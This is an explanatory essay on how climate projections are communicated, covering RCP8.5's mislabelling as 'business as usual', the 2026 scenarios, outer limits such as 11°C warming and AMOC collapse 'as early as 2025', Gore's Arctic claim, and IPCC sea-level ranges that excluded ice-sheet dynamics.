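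Most participants found the task easy and were confident in their answers, and they judged some emissions levels more likely than others. This counts against both equal weighting and the claim that experts have no basis for judging. But they disagreed widely, and they did not expect their colleagues to agree with them. In the largest of the three groups, the middle half of the central estimates spanned 37 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly as much as the world now emits. Six computer models that other researchers had used to generate probabilities gave a typical central estimate of 87 billion tonnes, 50% higher than the experts' 58 billion.

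Some people Ho and colleagues approached declined to take part because they objected to giving scenarios probabilities at all, so the 66 who did may lean towards Schneider's view. Many of the 66 had also worked on the same scenarios, which could have made their judgements more alike than those of independent experts. Even so, they could not agree on a single distribution, which is what Lempert and colleagues mean by deep uncertainty. Experts can supply odds for emissions, but anyone who publishes a single set has to choose whose odds to use.

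Schneider's other premise was that users would make up their own probabilities if experts didn't provide them. He tested it informally by asking his audiences to compare two SRES scenarios. The world grows rich on fossil fuels in A1FI, and grows rich while sharing more equally and moving to cleaner industries in B1. Out of thousands of people, no more than half a dozen thought B1 was more likely. Schneider took this as evidence that a proper survey would find the same.

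A show of hands demonstrates that people hold opinions about scenarios, but not that the opinions are good. The IPCC gave B1 a central estimate of 2.0°C above the 1980–2000 average in 2100, or roughly 2.6°C above 1850–1900. A1FI reaches 4.6°C when Hausfather runs it through a current emulator. The medium scenario of 2026, in which current policies continue, reaches 2.9°C and is therefore much closer to the path that almost nobody in Schneider's audiences chose. (They may still have answered his question correctly, since both SRES scenarios assumed no climate policy and the world has since adopted some.)

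The IPCC addressed this in 2007 by separating uncertainty about emissions from uncertainty about how the climate responds to them. It gave a warming range for each of six scenarios, such as 1.5°C to 2.9°C for B1 and 3.4°C to 6.1°C for A1FI, both relative to 1980–2000. Each range covered only the climate's response. This avoided the misleading combined range, but anyone who wanted a single figure for the future now had to pick a scenario, still without guidance on which was likely.

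### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Many of them picked RCP8.5, one of the Representative Concentration Pathways, the set of scenarios that followed SRES. Hausfather and colleagues recall that when its designers published it in 2011, global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars. A century of growing fossil fuel use did not seem far-fetched.

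RCP8.5's designers chose it to represent the high end of the available baseline scenarios, which assumed no climate policy, at around the 90th percentile. In RCP8.5, carbon dioxide emissions tripled by 2100, coal use grew fivefold, and vehicles ran on fuel made from coal once oil reserves ran out. Other baselines had slower growth or better technology, and some had total emissions as low as those of RCP4.5.

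The scenarios, like the models in a climate ensemble, were not drawn at random, so the 90th percentile here is only a position in a list. It does not mean that the world had a 10% chance of emitting that much or more.

Hausfather and colleagues blame the change of meaning partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The word "baseline" was easy to misread. Ho and colleagues quote an IPCC definition in which a baseline assumes no new climate policies, along with a note that people often use the term interchangeably with "reference scenario". They add that researchers generally understand a baseline as a middle-of-the-road path on which current trends continue. An energy modeller could therefore call RCP8.5 "a baseline", meaning one of many possible worlds without new policies, and a reader could easily think it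 meant the path the world was on.

Researchers also had few official reference scenarios to choose from. In *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of how RCP8.5 is used, lists only three from the past 15 years: RCP8.5, SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0. The two SSP scenarios belong to the 2017 set, so for several years RCP8.5 was the only one. A researcher who wanted to show what climate policy could achieve would naturally compare RCP8.5 with a lower path such as RCP4.5 and credit policy with the difference. Pielke objects that studies often misrepresented the 4.5 scenarios as successes of climate policy. Some baselines had emissions that low without any policy, so part of the difference could come from assumptions about population, economic growth and technology.

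High scenarios also appeal to modellers for a practical reason. Natural variability obscures the effects of small changes in emissions, so modellers need many runs to tell one low scenario from another, as Van Vuuren and colleagues point out. Under very high emissions, the effects stand out after a few runs.

The number of studies that mislabelled RCP8.5 as business as usual is uncertain. Pielke writes that "tens of thousands of studies" relied on the three scenarios, but gives no source for the number. That figure would also include studies that correctly presented RCP8.5 as a worst case, so it does not measure how many mislabelled it.

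### Critics and defenders

One criticism of RCP8.5 was that its coal use might be impossible. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that it was doubtful whether the world had that much recoverable coal. If they were right, the scenario had been unrealistic from the start.

In a 2020 *Nature* commentary, Hausfather and Glen Peters instead emphasised how the world had changed, arguing that falling clean energy costs and a plateau in coal use were making RCP8.5 less plausible every year. They urged researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. Hausfather and Ritchie had already proposed a replacement in 2019, writing that "business as usual" now meant about 3°C of warming.

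Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later in 2020, in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They calculated that the world's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the scenario's, and argued that the scenario was also the best match to expected emissions up to 2050. They concluded that RCP8.5 remained useful for studying the next few decades.

Their comparison is a weak test of whether the scenario describes 2100, which was the use that had caused the trouble. Scenarios start from the same present and diverge slowly, so a close match over 15 years is little help in predicting whether emissions will triple by the end of the century. Recent emissions have in any case largely followed the middle-of-the-road scenario, according to *New global emission scenarios*, an explanation from Utrecht University, where Van Vuuren works.

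### The 2026 scenarios

The scenario designers abandoned the highest path in April 2026. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. They proposed seven new scenarios without any equivalent of RCP8.5, and the final versions came out in September. Hausfather used the FaIR emulator to estimate the warming under each scenario.

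| Scenario | What it assumes | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | governments roll back climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 2.6°C to 4.4°C |
| High-to-Low | as High until mid-century, then rapid cuts | 2,566 | 2.8°C | 2.1°C to 4.0°C |
| Medium | policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 2.2°C to 3.9°C |
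| Medium-to-Low | as Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | 1,757 | 2.3°C | 1.7°C to 3.3°C |
| Low | warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C | 1.3°C to 2.7°C |
| Low-to-Negative | later cuts, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7°C | 1.2°C to 2.5°C |
| Very Low | cuts as fast as is plausible | 310 | 1.6°C | 1.1°C to 2.5°C |

The central estimates run from 1.6°C to 3.3°C, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set in the same emulator. The bottom of the range rose because the old lowest scenario had emissions falling rapidly from 2020, which did not happen. The top fell because carbon dioxide emissions in High are only half those in SSP5-8.5. This was the first such fall in four generations of scenarios; the highest scenarios in the previous three all reach between 4.6°C and 4.9°C.

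High also has only about three-quarters of the emissions of SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario in the old set. Pielke writes that the designers declared SSP3-7.0 implausible too. In their paper, they call only SSP5-8.5 implausible, but they designed High to be as high as plausible, so any scenario far above it would seem implausible as well.

Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgement and say that the future could fall outside their range. Their judgement about High also rests on the artificial assumption that climate change does no damage to the economy that produces the emissions. They left this damage out so that researchers who use the scenarios to estimate it would not count it twice.

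The designers still give no probabilities. They write that recent attempts to calculate them depend on choices that many of their colleagues do not share. Yet they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect High and Very Low to be less likely than the scenarios in between. Calling SSP5-8.5 implausible therefore means that its probability is negligible. This partly meets Schneider's demand, since users now know which paths the designers consider too unlikely to include and which of the included paths they consider less likely, but users still have no figures to put into a calculation.

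The designers also tried to prevent another "business as usual". The new set does not include a baseline that assumes no climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is not business as usual and that Medium is not the most likely outcome. But by July Pielke was suggesting that the range from Medium-to-Low to Medium could serve as a baseline. He may have good grounds, but he was doing what Schneider had predicted users would do.

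Warming could still reach 4°C or more with lower emissions than those in RCP8.5. Utrecht University says this could happen under the High scenario if the climate is more sensitive than the best estimate, or if warming releases more carbon from land and sea. Fitting a lognormal curve to the figures for High gives a roughly one in seven chance of exceeding 4°C in 2100. Hausfather puts the chance by 2150 at about 60% under High and about 25% under Medium. The central estimate of warming under High in 2150 is about the same as under RCP8.5 in 2100.

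### Progress or correction?

President Trump declared the old projections "WRONG!", while researchers are debating how much of the fall in projected warming to credit to real progress. The medium scenario is about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5. Technology and policy have prevented that much warming if the world had been heading for RCP8.5, but if that scenario was never realistic, some or all of the difference comes from correcting a mistake.

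Hausfather and colleagues argue that the 1.7°C difference reflects both progress and a correction. They compare the 2.8°C of warming in the illustrative medium scenario, which Van Vuuren and colleagues published in April, with the average of about 3.5°C across the baselines in the IPCC's database. They count this 0.7°C gap, about two-fifths of the total, as progress and the remaining 1.0°C as correction. They acknowledge that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. Some baselines had emissions close to those now expected under current policies, and measured against one of these, there has been almost no progress.

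The average baseline has the same weakness as Wigley and Raper's equal weights, because it depends on which scenarios people wrote. Estimates published before the Paris Agreement of 2015 provide better support, because they don't rely on hindsight. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expected 3.5°C of warming, and Climate Action Tracker 3.6°C. By May 2026 Climate Action Tracker's estimate had fallen by about 1°C, to 2.6°C, though its latest figure is 2.7°C. It's harder to say who deserves the credit, because solar power became cheap through American research, German and Japanese subsidies and Chinese investment, some of it long before the Paris Agreement.

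In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026) emphasizes correction, calling SSP5-8.5 and SSP3-7.0 "ridiculously extreme" and updating a test he published with two colleagues in 2022. The test keeps only the scenarios in the IPCC's database in which fossil fuel emissions grow between 2005 and 2050 at close to the rate implied by observations and the IEA's projections. The median warming in those scenarios is 2.1°C, and none has a central estimate above 3°C.

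The result depends on which projection he uses. The median is 2.1°C with the IEA's stated policies scenario and 2.7°C with its current policies scenario. The test also uses emissions up to 2025, so it can show that RCP8.5 is implausible now but not that it was implausible in 2011. The argument about coal reserves is more relevant to 2011 because it did not depend on later events, but it may not be decisive either. In the new High scenario, the world also burns considerably more fossil fuel than companies could extract from known reserves at current prices, and Van Vuuren and colleagues still consider the scenario plausible because estimates of undiscovered or costlier deposits are larger.

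The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hausfather and colleagues accept that a tripling of emissions may not have been particularly plausible even in 2011. They maintain that a doubling was possible then, and that avoiding it counts as progress.

They differ more on what to do with the research that used the old scenarios. Pielke wants scientists to reconsider it carefully. Hausfather and colleagues reply that the damage projected in those studies could still occur, and that the IPCC has raised its assessment of the risks at any given level of warming. Whether a finding still holds depends on how the researchers expressed it. An estimate of crop losses at 3°C of warming does not depend on how quickly the world gets there, provided farmers' ability to adapt doesn't change much in the meantime, but an estimate of losses "by 2100" that assumed RCP8.5 needs a later date or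 a smaller loss.

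## Outer limits quoted as forecasts: "up to", "could" and "as early as"

An extreme figure that reaches the public can come from a very high emissions scenario, or from the outer limit of a single study's results under any scenario. An outer limit is a value at or near the end of a range, such as the 95th percentile of warming or the earliest year in an interval of dates. Expressions such as "up to", "could" and "as early as" let a writer quote an outer limit without writing anything false.

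A statement with "could" is true if the outcome has any chance of happening. About 2% of the May 2026 runs for the medium scenario reached 4°C in 2100, so "the world could warm by 4°C" is true. "Warming could stay below 2°C" is also true, and that outcome has about the same chance on the lognormal curve.

"Up to" introduces the highest value, which in a set of model runs tends to rise with the number of runs. On the same curve, the level that an average of one run would exceed is about 4.2°C for 100 runs, 4.7°C for 841 and 5.8°C for 84,100, while the median stays at 2.8°C. Increasing the number of runs from 841 to 84,100 would thus raise the "up to" figure by more than a degree without any new evidence about the climate.

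"As early as" works the same way for dates. If a 95% interval has equal tails, the event has a 2.5% chance of coming before the interval's first year. "Perhaps not until" the last year would be just as accurate, but a reader who sees only one end of the interval can't tell how far away the other end is or where most of the probability lies.

### Eleven degrees from a screensaver

Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005), in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases*, tested how much one model's climate sensitivity changed when they altered its settings for clouds and rain. Their project, climateprediction.net, used idle time on the home computers of more than 90,000 volunteers. They gave each of six settings, such as the speed at which ice falls through a cloud, two or three values that experts considered plausible. Every simulation included 15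 years with doubled carbon dioxide, and the team fitted a curve to the warming in those years to estimate where it would level off.

The analysis covered 2,578 simulations. Removing duplicates and unstable runs, and averaging those with identical settings, left 414 versions of the model. Six of these cooled because of the simplified ocean and were excluded. The remaining 408 had sensitivities from 1.9°C to 11.5°C. Most lay near 3.4°C, the value for the unaltered model, and 4.2%, about 17 versions, exceeded 8°C.

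That 4.2% is a share of model versions, not a probability. When Stainforth and colleagues left out every version with a changed entrainment coefficient, which controls how much surrounding air mixes into rising clouds, none of the remaining versions exceeded 8°C. Leaving out changes to a different setting raised the share to 4.9%. They wrote that they could not provide an objective probability distribution. They also could not reject the most sensitive versions, which reproduced the average present-day climate about as well as other leading models did.

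The only result in the press release, *Bleak first results from the world's largest climate change experiment* (2005), was that temperatures could eventually rise "by up to 11°C" if carbon dioxide doubled. The release omitted the 3.4°C figure and the share of versions with very high values. Right after the 11°C claim, it said that carbon dioxide was expected to reach the doubled level around the middle of the century. *Alarming results from world's largest climate change study*, a news item on CORDIS, the European Commission's research site, combined the two statements and put the 11°C rise at mid-century.

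Other journalists kept more of the range. In *Alarm at new climate warning*, Black (2005) opened with "as much as 11C" but gave the lowest result, 2°C, further down the article and explained that large rises would take at least a century. Brahic, writing for SciDev.Net, gave the range of 2°C to 11°C near the top. Giving the range is better than giving only one end of it, but it doesn't show readers that most of the results were close to 3.4°C.

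In the BBC's *A load of hot air?* (2006), the project's principal investigator, Myles Allen, blamed journalists for embroidering the press release without reading the paper. The BBC also asked several climate scientists to read both documents, and all of them criticised the prominence of the 11°C figure. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, replied to Allen in *How not to write a press release* (2006) that anyone who read the release could have predicted coverage that focused on 11°C and treated it as a new prediction. Schmidt rejected the idea that the scientists had deliberately misled anyone, and he accepted Allen's argument that the average was not much of a finding because it mainly reflected the model they had started with. The study's new finding was the width of the range, so a headline of "3.4°C" would have missed the point too. But the release should have indicated how likely the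 high values were.

There was already evidence that a sensitivity as high as 11°C was very unlikely. Two days after the paper came out, Schmidt and Rahmstorf (2005), in *11ºC warming, climate crisis in 10 years?*, pointed out that Stainforth's team had tested the versions only against annual averages of today's climate, which leave out the seasons. The last ice age provides a harder test. The planet was then about 5.5°C colder than in pre-industrial times, with a forcing about 6.6 watts per square metre lower. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the implied sensitivity is 5.5 × 3.7 / 6.6, or about 3°C, give or take a degree. By the same arithmetic, a sensitivity of 11°C would have made the ice age about 20°C colder than pre-industrial times. The IPCC's current very likely range for sensitivity ends at 5°C.

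### The Atlantic circulation "as early as 2025"

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm water north near the surface and returns cold water at depth. Its collapse could cool parts of Europe by 5°C to 10°C, according to an interview in The Conversation. In its Sixth Assessment, the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100, down from high confidence in earlier assessments. Yet *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes* (2026) recounts that none of the latest generation of models showed such a collapse.

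In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), the physicist Peter Ditlevsen and his sister Susanne, a statistician, tried to calculate a collapse date from observations. Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in for its strength. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the global average.

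Their method relies on a property of some systems that approach a tipping point: they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. A ball in a bowl behaves in this way if the bowl gradually flattens. The ball rolls further from the centre after each knock and takes longer to return. The Ditlevsens described the circulation with the equation

dX = −[A(X − m)² + λ] dt + σ dB

Here X is the temperature record used to represent the circulation's strength, dB is random noise, and A, m and σ are constants to estimate from the data. The quantity λ measures how close the system is to tipping. While λ is negative, the circulation has a stable state, and disturbances die away at a rate of about 2√(A|λ|). As λ rises towards zero, that rate falls and the variance of the record, roughly σ²/(4√(A|λ|)), grows. The Ditlevsens could therefore estimate λ from the growing variance. They assumed that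 λ was constant until 1924 and then rose in a straight line, which they extended to the year when λ reaches zero.

The Ditlevsens' published estimate in July 2023 was 2057, with a 95% interval of 2025 to 2095. To get the interval, they generated 1,000 artificial records from the fitted model and estimated a date from each. About 25 of those dates fell before 2025. The interval accounts for chance fluctuations in the record but assumes the model is right. They acknowledged in the paper that other mechanisms might be at work, in which case the uncertainty would be larger.

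The University of Copenhagen's press release, *Gloomy climate calculation* (2023), opened with a shutdown "around the year 2060". A copy on the news site ENN shows that it also gave 2057 as the most likely year and attached "95 percent certainty" to the interval, without saying that this depended on the model being right. The release's main date was therefore close to the centre of the distribution, unlike in the 11°C case. The Ditlevsens spoke to more than 70 journalists, and most of the resulting articles still used the early end of the interval, "as early as 2025", according to Harmsen's *The climate scientist's dilemma* (2023).

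The wording varied, and small changes altered the meaning:

- The Guardian's headline, *Gulf Stream could collapse as early as 2025, study suggests* (Carrington, 2023), had only the early end, though the article soon gave the interval and a central estimate of 2050.
- CNN (2023) put the middle of the century first and "even as early as 2025" second.
- Jaynes (2023) had the whole interval in the headline, *Gulf Stream Could Collapse Between 2025 and 2095*.
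- Scimex's *The Atlantic Ocean current could collapse by 2050*, a briefing for journalists, had "no later than 2095", which turned the end of a 95% interval into a deadline.
- The design magazine Domus published *Gulf Stream could disappear by 2025* (Brandoli, 2023) at a web address containing the words "likely to collapse by 2025". An event with a chance of about one in 40, even if the model was right, had become a likely one.

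Several of these headlines also named the Gulf Stream, which is only part of the circulation. Winds would keep the Gulf Stream moving even if the overturning stopped.

In August 2025 the Ditlevsens published an *Author Correction* (2025) after another researcher found an error in their code. Fixing it moved the central estimate by eight years, to 2065, and changed the interval to 2037 to 2109. The early end, which headlines had quoted as 2025, moved by 12 years and the late end by 14. The headline date was therefore less stable than the central estimate, which many headlines had left out.

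The choice of temperature record matters more than the coding error. The corrected paper includes results for three versions:

| Global average subtracted | Estimated year of tipping | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| twice | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

The Ditlevsens preferred the middle version because it agreed best with more direct estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004. But subtracting the global average once, as earlier researchers had, delays the estimate by 58 years. None of the three intervals includes the uncertainty about which version is right.

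Other researchers doubt that anyone can date a collapse this way. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) stated their conclusion in their title, *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions the assumption that the circulation will tip in the way the equation describes. A system can also tip because of a random shock, or because conditions change too fast for it to adjust. It is also unclear whether the collapses in climate models are permanent switches between two stable states.

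Recent model studies disagree about the danger of the Atlantic overturning circulation collapsing. In *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models under extreme greenhouse gas levels or large inflows of fresh water, and a weakened circulation continued in all of them. They concluded that a collapse this century is unlikely, and a later correction defined collapse as a flow below 6 million cubic metres per second. The present flow is about 17 million, so the circulation could lose more than half its strength without counting as a collapse.

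In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) found that the circulation in their model stayed stable up to 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose very slowly, but collapsed at about 2°C when it rose faster. If the real ocean behaves like this, the date of a collapse depends on future emissions and can't be found by extending a straight line from past temperatures. In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) used another model, in which the circulation weakened to levels that count as collapse but recovered promptly when the planet cooled. A collapse remains a serious possibility, but researchers have no agreed distribution of dates from which to take an "as early as" date.

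### Al Gore and the ice-free Arctic summer

On 14 December 2009 Al Gore, the former US vice-president, told the UN climate summit in Copenhagen that there was a 75% chance the Arctic ice cap would be completely ice-free during some of the summer months within five to seven years, or by 2014 to 2016. He attributed the figure to the climatologist Wieslaw Maslowski.

Maslowski worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, where researchers modelled the thickness of the ice as well as its extent, according to the Red Deer Advocate. Thinning ice can lose much of its volume before its area shrinks, so a trend in volume can reach zero earlier than a trend in area. In 2007 Maslowski suggested that a nearly ice-free summer might come as early as 2013. Other forecasters expected it later, and in April 2009 the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration estimated that the summer ice might nearly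 disappear within three decades, the Red Deer Advocate reported.

Maslowski told The Times that it was "unclear to me how this figure was arrived at". Devlin (2009) reported that he denied having supplied the 75% and expected the Arctic to become nearly ice-free, with some ice remaining beyond 2020. Gore's office issued a correction saying that he had meant nearly ice-free. It also described the 75% as a ballpark figure from a conversation several years earlier, according to Westword's *Who do you believe about vanishing Arctic ice*. Gore had not invented the early date, however. National Review's *Planet Gore*, a blog hostile to him, reported that the Danish Climate Centre had published such a prediction by Maslowski less than two weeks before the speech.

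The Times shortened the forecast further. In *Inconvenient truth for Al Gore as his North Pole sums don't add up*, Devlin, Webster and Naughton (2009) quoted Gore's statement but summarised it as a claim that the Arctic could be ice-free "in five years", leaving out the seven-year upper limit and the 75% chance.

The ice did not disappear. Satellites measured a September minimum above 4 million square kilometres in each year from 2014 to 2016. Even in 2012, a record low at the time, the minimum was about 3.4 million. Scientists now call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million square kilometres remain, since some ice persists along the northern coasts of Greenland and Canada. The Arctic was far from that threshold, so the dispute over "completely" and "nearly" ice-free made no difference to the outcome.

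The IPCC concluded in 2021 that the Arctic is likely to be practically ice-free in at least one September before 2050 under all five of its emissions scenarios. That is much closer to the American agency's 2009 estimate than to Gore's.

Gore's error differed from the others because he gave a probability, and a high one, for a date at the early end of scientists' forecasts. If he had said only that the ice "could" vanish by 2016, he would not have been contradicted when it didn't, but a 75% chance gave people a reason to check.

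### Why readers take a possibility for a forecast

In *It can become 5°C warmer*, the psychologists Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018) showed participants a range of projected outcomes and asked them to complete statements about what "can" happen. People tended to choose the top of the range, a pattern the researchers call the extremity effect. Yet people also thought that outcomes described this way were fairly probable. A speaker may therefore use "can" for the least likely value in a range, while the listener takes it to mean something that may well happen.

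Both responses make sense in ordinary conversation. If a journey can take three hours in bad traffic, a warning that it "can take two" leaves out the useful part, so speakers name the maximum. Listeners assume that nobody would mention three hours unless it were realistic.

Juanchich and Sirota (2017) tested a related pattern in *How much will the sea level rise?* In four experiments, participants read about a distribution of possible rises and chose a number of inches to complete a prediction such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise...". They then judged how probable that rise was. Across the experiments, 59% of the predictions worded without numerical probabilities used an extreme value. Participants' beliefs about climate change did not predict who would choose one, which suggests that the tendency is not limited to people alarmed about climate change. Participants' probability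 judgements also differed markedly from the frequencies they had just seen.

Adding a numerical probability to the words made people less likely to choose extremes for low- and medium-probability predictions, but not for high-probability ones. It did not consistently make their judgements match the frequencies. These were sentence-completion tasks, and people reading a whole article may do better. Even so, the results suggest that a headline with "could" will mislead many readers who are not already inclined towards alarm.

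### Does a small chance of disaster deserve the headline?

A journalist might defend "as early as 2025" by arguing that a small chance of a terrible outcome can matter more than a large chance of a mild one. The principle is sound because, as Schneider argued, risk is probability multiplied by consequence. If a collapse would do 100 units of damage, a 2.5% chance of it adds 2.5 units to the expected loss, while a 50% chance of 4 units of damage adds only 2.

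But the calculation depends on the 2.5%. With a 0.1% chance, the same collapse would add only 0.1 units. A reader who is told the consequence but not the probability cannot tell these cases apart, so the argument supports reporting the small chance along with its size.

The planner's formula also shows who should act on the outer limit. Suppose a country must choose a deadline for being ready for a collapse. If it takes the Ditlevsens' original distribution at face value, it should aim for 2025 only if each year of being late would do 39 times as much harm as each year of being early. Some preparations may meet that test. But most readers were not choosing a deadline, and a central estimate of 2057 was alarming enough to justify a headline.

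The defence is harder to apply to the 11°C result, because Stainforth and colleagues had no probability to multiply. They could reasonably argue that nobody should ignore a possibility just because its odds are unknown. In that case, readers need to know that scientists could not say how likely the figure was and that evidence from past climates counted against it.

### What the sentence has to contain

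An outer limit is informative when the same sentence, or the next one, also gives its probability, the central value and the conditions on which both depend. Writers can easily leave out the conditions because the sentence reads well without them. The UK's Environment Agency publicised research on the next 1,000 years with figures of 15°C of warming and 11 metres of sea-level rise. The BBC reported that the lead author, Tim Lenton, was unhappy because his work implied that even a century of inaction would bring only a fraction of the worst case. The agency's head of environment policy replied that the release contained nothing "actually incorrect". That may be true, but readers could not have understood the figures without knowing how long emissions had to continue.

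An adequate account of the climateprediction.net study would be: "When scientists varied the cloud and rain settings of one climate model, most versions eventually warmed by around 3.4°C after carbon dioxide doubled. About 4% warmed by more than 8°C and one by more than 11°C, but the scientists cannot say how likely such warming is in reality." An adequate account of the 2023 Atlantic circulation study would be: "If the circulation is steadily approaching a tipping point, as two researchers assume, it will probably collapse around 2057, with about a one-in-40 chance of collapse before 2025. The IPCC does not expect a collapse this century."

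Both are longer than a headline. If only one number fits, the central value with its main condition is safer for a general audience. "Around mid-century, if the method is right" takes up little more space than "as early as 2025".

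## Sea level: ranges that leave out what cannot be quantified

The headlines about 11°C of warming and a collapse of the Atlantic circulation by 2025 gave extreme outcomes too much prominence, while sea-level projections have given them too little. In 2007 the IPCC published a range that excluded any future increase in how fast ice flows off Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists had no reliable way to calculate it. Anyone who took the top of that range as the worst case therefore underestimated the risk.

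### Why the ice sheets are different

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. Between 1900 and 2018, melting glaciers caused about 41% of the rise, expansion 38% and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica 29%, according to Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. (These add up to more than 100% because people stored extra water on land, mostly behind dams, which offset 8%.)

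Glaciers will matter less than the ice sheets in the long run, because all the ice left in them would raise the sea by only about 32 cm. *Warming of +1.5 °C is too high for polar ice sheets* reports that Greenland holds enough ice to raise it by 7.4 metres, West Antarctica by 5.3 metres and East Antarctica by 52.2 metres. Losing even a small part of that ice by 2100 would outweigh all other contributions to sea level rise.

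Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock far below sea level, and in many places the rock slopes downwards towards the interior. Floating ice shelves around the edge hold back the ice behind them. If warm water thins a shelf, the glaciers behind it speed up, and the line where the ice starts to float retreats inland. The ice is thicker there, so more of it flows out, which causes further retreat. Glaciologists call this process marine ice sheet instability.

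A second process, marine ice cliff instability, is more disputed. Meltwater and rain can break up an ice shelf and leave a bare cliff at the glacier's edge. Where the ice is more than about 800 metres thick, the cliff rises more than 90 metres above the water and may collapse under its own weight, exposing another unstable cliff behind it.

Nobody has watched an ice sheet of this size collapse, and experts disagree about how much cliff collapse matters. For 2300 under SSP5-8.5, a model that includes it gives a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods the IPCC considered give 1.7 to 6.3 metres. Averaging the two would give about 8 metres, which lies outside both ranges. Lempert and colleagues described this kind of deep uncertainty for future emissions, but here it concerns physics. Kopp and colleagues call it ambiguity and measure it by how far apart the competing probability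 distributions are.

### 18 to 59 centimetres

The IPCC left rapid ice loss out of the tables in its first three assessments because it judged such loss improbable. In 2001 it called a major loss of West Antarctic ice this century "very unlikely". By 2007, satellites had shown glaciers speeding up in ways that no ice-sheet model could explain, and the IPCC decided it could no longer estimate the odds of rapid loss.

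The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 cm between 1980–1999 and 2090–2099. That range ran from the low end of the lowest scenario to the high end of the highest, and the IPCC said it could not assess how likely even the individual scenarios' ranges were. The calculation assumed that the ice sheets would keep flowing at the rates observed from 1993 to 2003. In the highest scenario, the best estimates were 28 cm from the expansion of warming seawater, 12 cm from glaciers, and nothing overall from the ice sheets, because snowfall and surface melting together offset the 3 cm added by ice flow.

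The IPCC stated in the table's heading that the ranges excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". In the text, it added that the upper ends would rise by 10 to 20 cm if ice flow sped up in proportion to warming, and that it could not rule out larger values or give an upper bound.

Germany's delegation, which included the climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf, wanted to remove ice flow from the table altogether. The range would have been slightly lower, but readers would have known exactly what it covered. Rahmstorf wrote on RealClimate (2007) that the proposal got no support, partly because the IPCC's authors could not recalculate the numbers quickly.

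### Why the 95th percentiles don't add up

Taking out one component requires a recalculation because the ends of ranges do not add or subtract like ordinary numbers. Suppose that expansion and ice loss each have a median of 20 cm and a 95th percentile of 30 cm, follow bell curves, and vary independently. The median of the total is 40 cm. It is tempting to add the 95th percentiles too and get 60 cm, but the total would reach 60 cm only if both components were unusually high, or one was extremely high. For independent bell curves, the distances from the median combine as squares:

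√(10² + 10²) = 14 cm

The 95th percentile of the total is therefore 54 cm, and the chance of exceeding 60 cm is about 1%, not 5%. The error grows with the number of components. With four like these, adding the 95th percentiles gives 120 cm, but the 95th percentile of the total is 100 cm. The chance of exceeding 120 cm is about 1 in 2,000.

The same effect appears in the 2007 table. In the highest scenario, the upper ends for expansion (41 cm) and land ice (23 cm) add up to 64 cm, but the upper end of the total is 59 cm. The lower ends add up to 21 cm, while the lower end of the total is 26 cm.

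Adding percentiles is correct only if the components always rise and fall together. If they are partly linked, the result lies between that sum and the figure for independent components. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95th percentile in the first example is 57 cm. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore publish a range that is too narrow. This matters for ice sheets because the same warm ocean or air can affect several of them at once.

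### How the caveat was lost

Many reports of the 2007 assessment presented it as good news. Some said that the IPCC had lowered its upper limit for sea level rise from 88 cm to 59 cm. Others gave the new figure as 43 cm, which was a central figure for the highest scenario in earlier drafts. But the 88 cm, from the 2001 report, included an allowance for uncertainty about land ice, and without that allowance the upper limit was 70 cm. Rahmstorf calculated that using the 2007 report's end date would lower this to 65 cm, and that also using its narrower interval would lower it to about 62 cm. Calculated on the same basis, the upper limit therefore fell from about 62 cm to 59 cm.

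Rahmstorf argued that 59 cm was not a worst case. Faster ice flow could add 20 cm or more, and the sea-level range also left out the warmest of the IPCC's temperature projections, which might add another 15 cm. Models had also simulated a rise of 1.2 mm a year for 1961–2003, when the sea had risen by 1.8 mm a year.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Future Sea Level Changes* kept the caveat. It gave the 18 to 59 cm range and then explained that faster ice flow would raise the scenarios' upper ends to between 48 and 79 cm.

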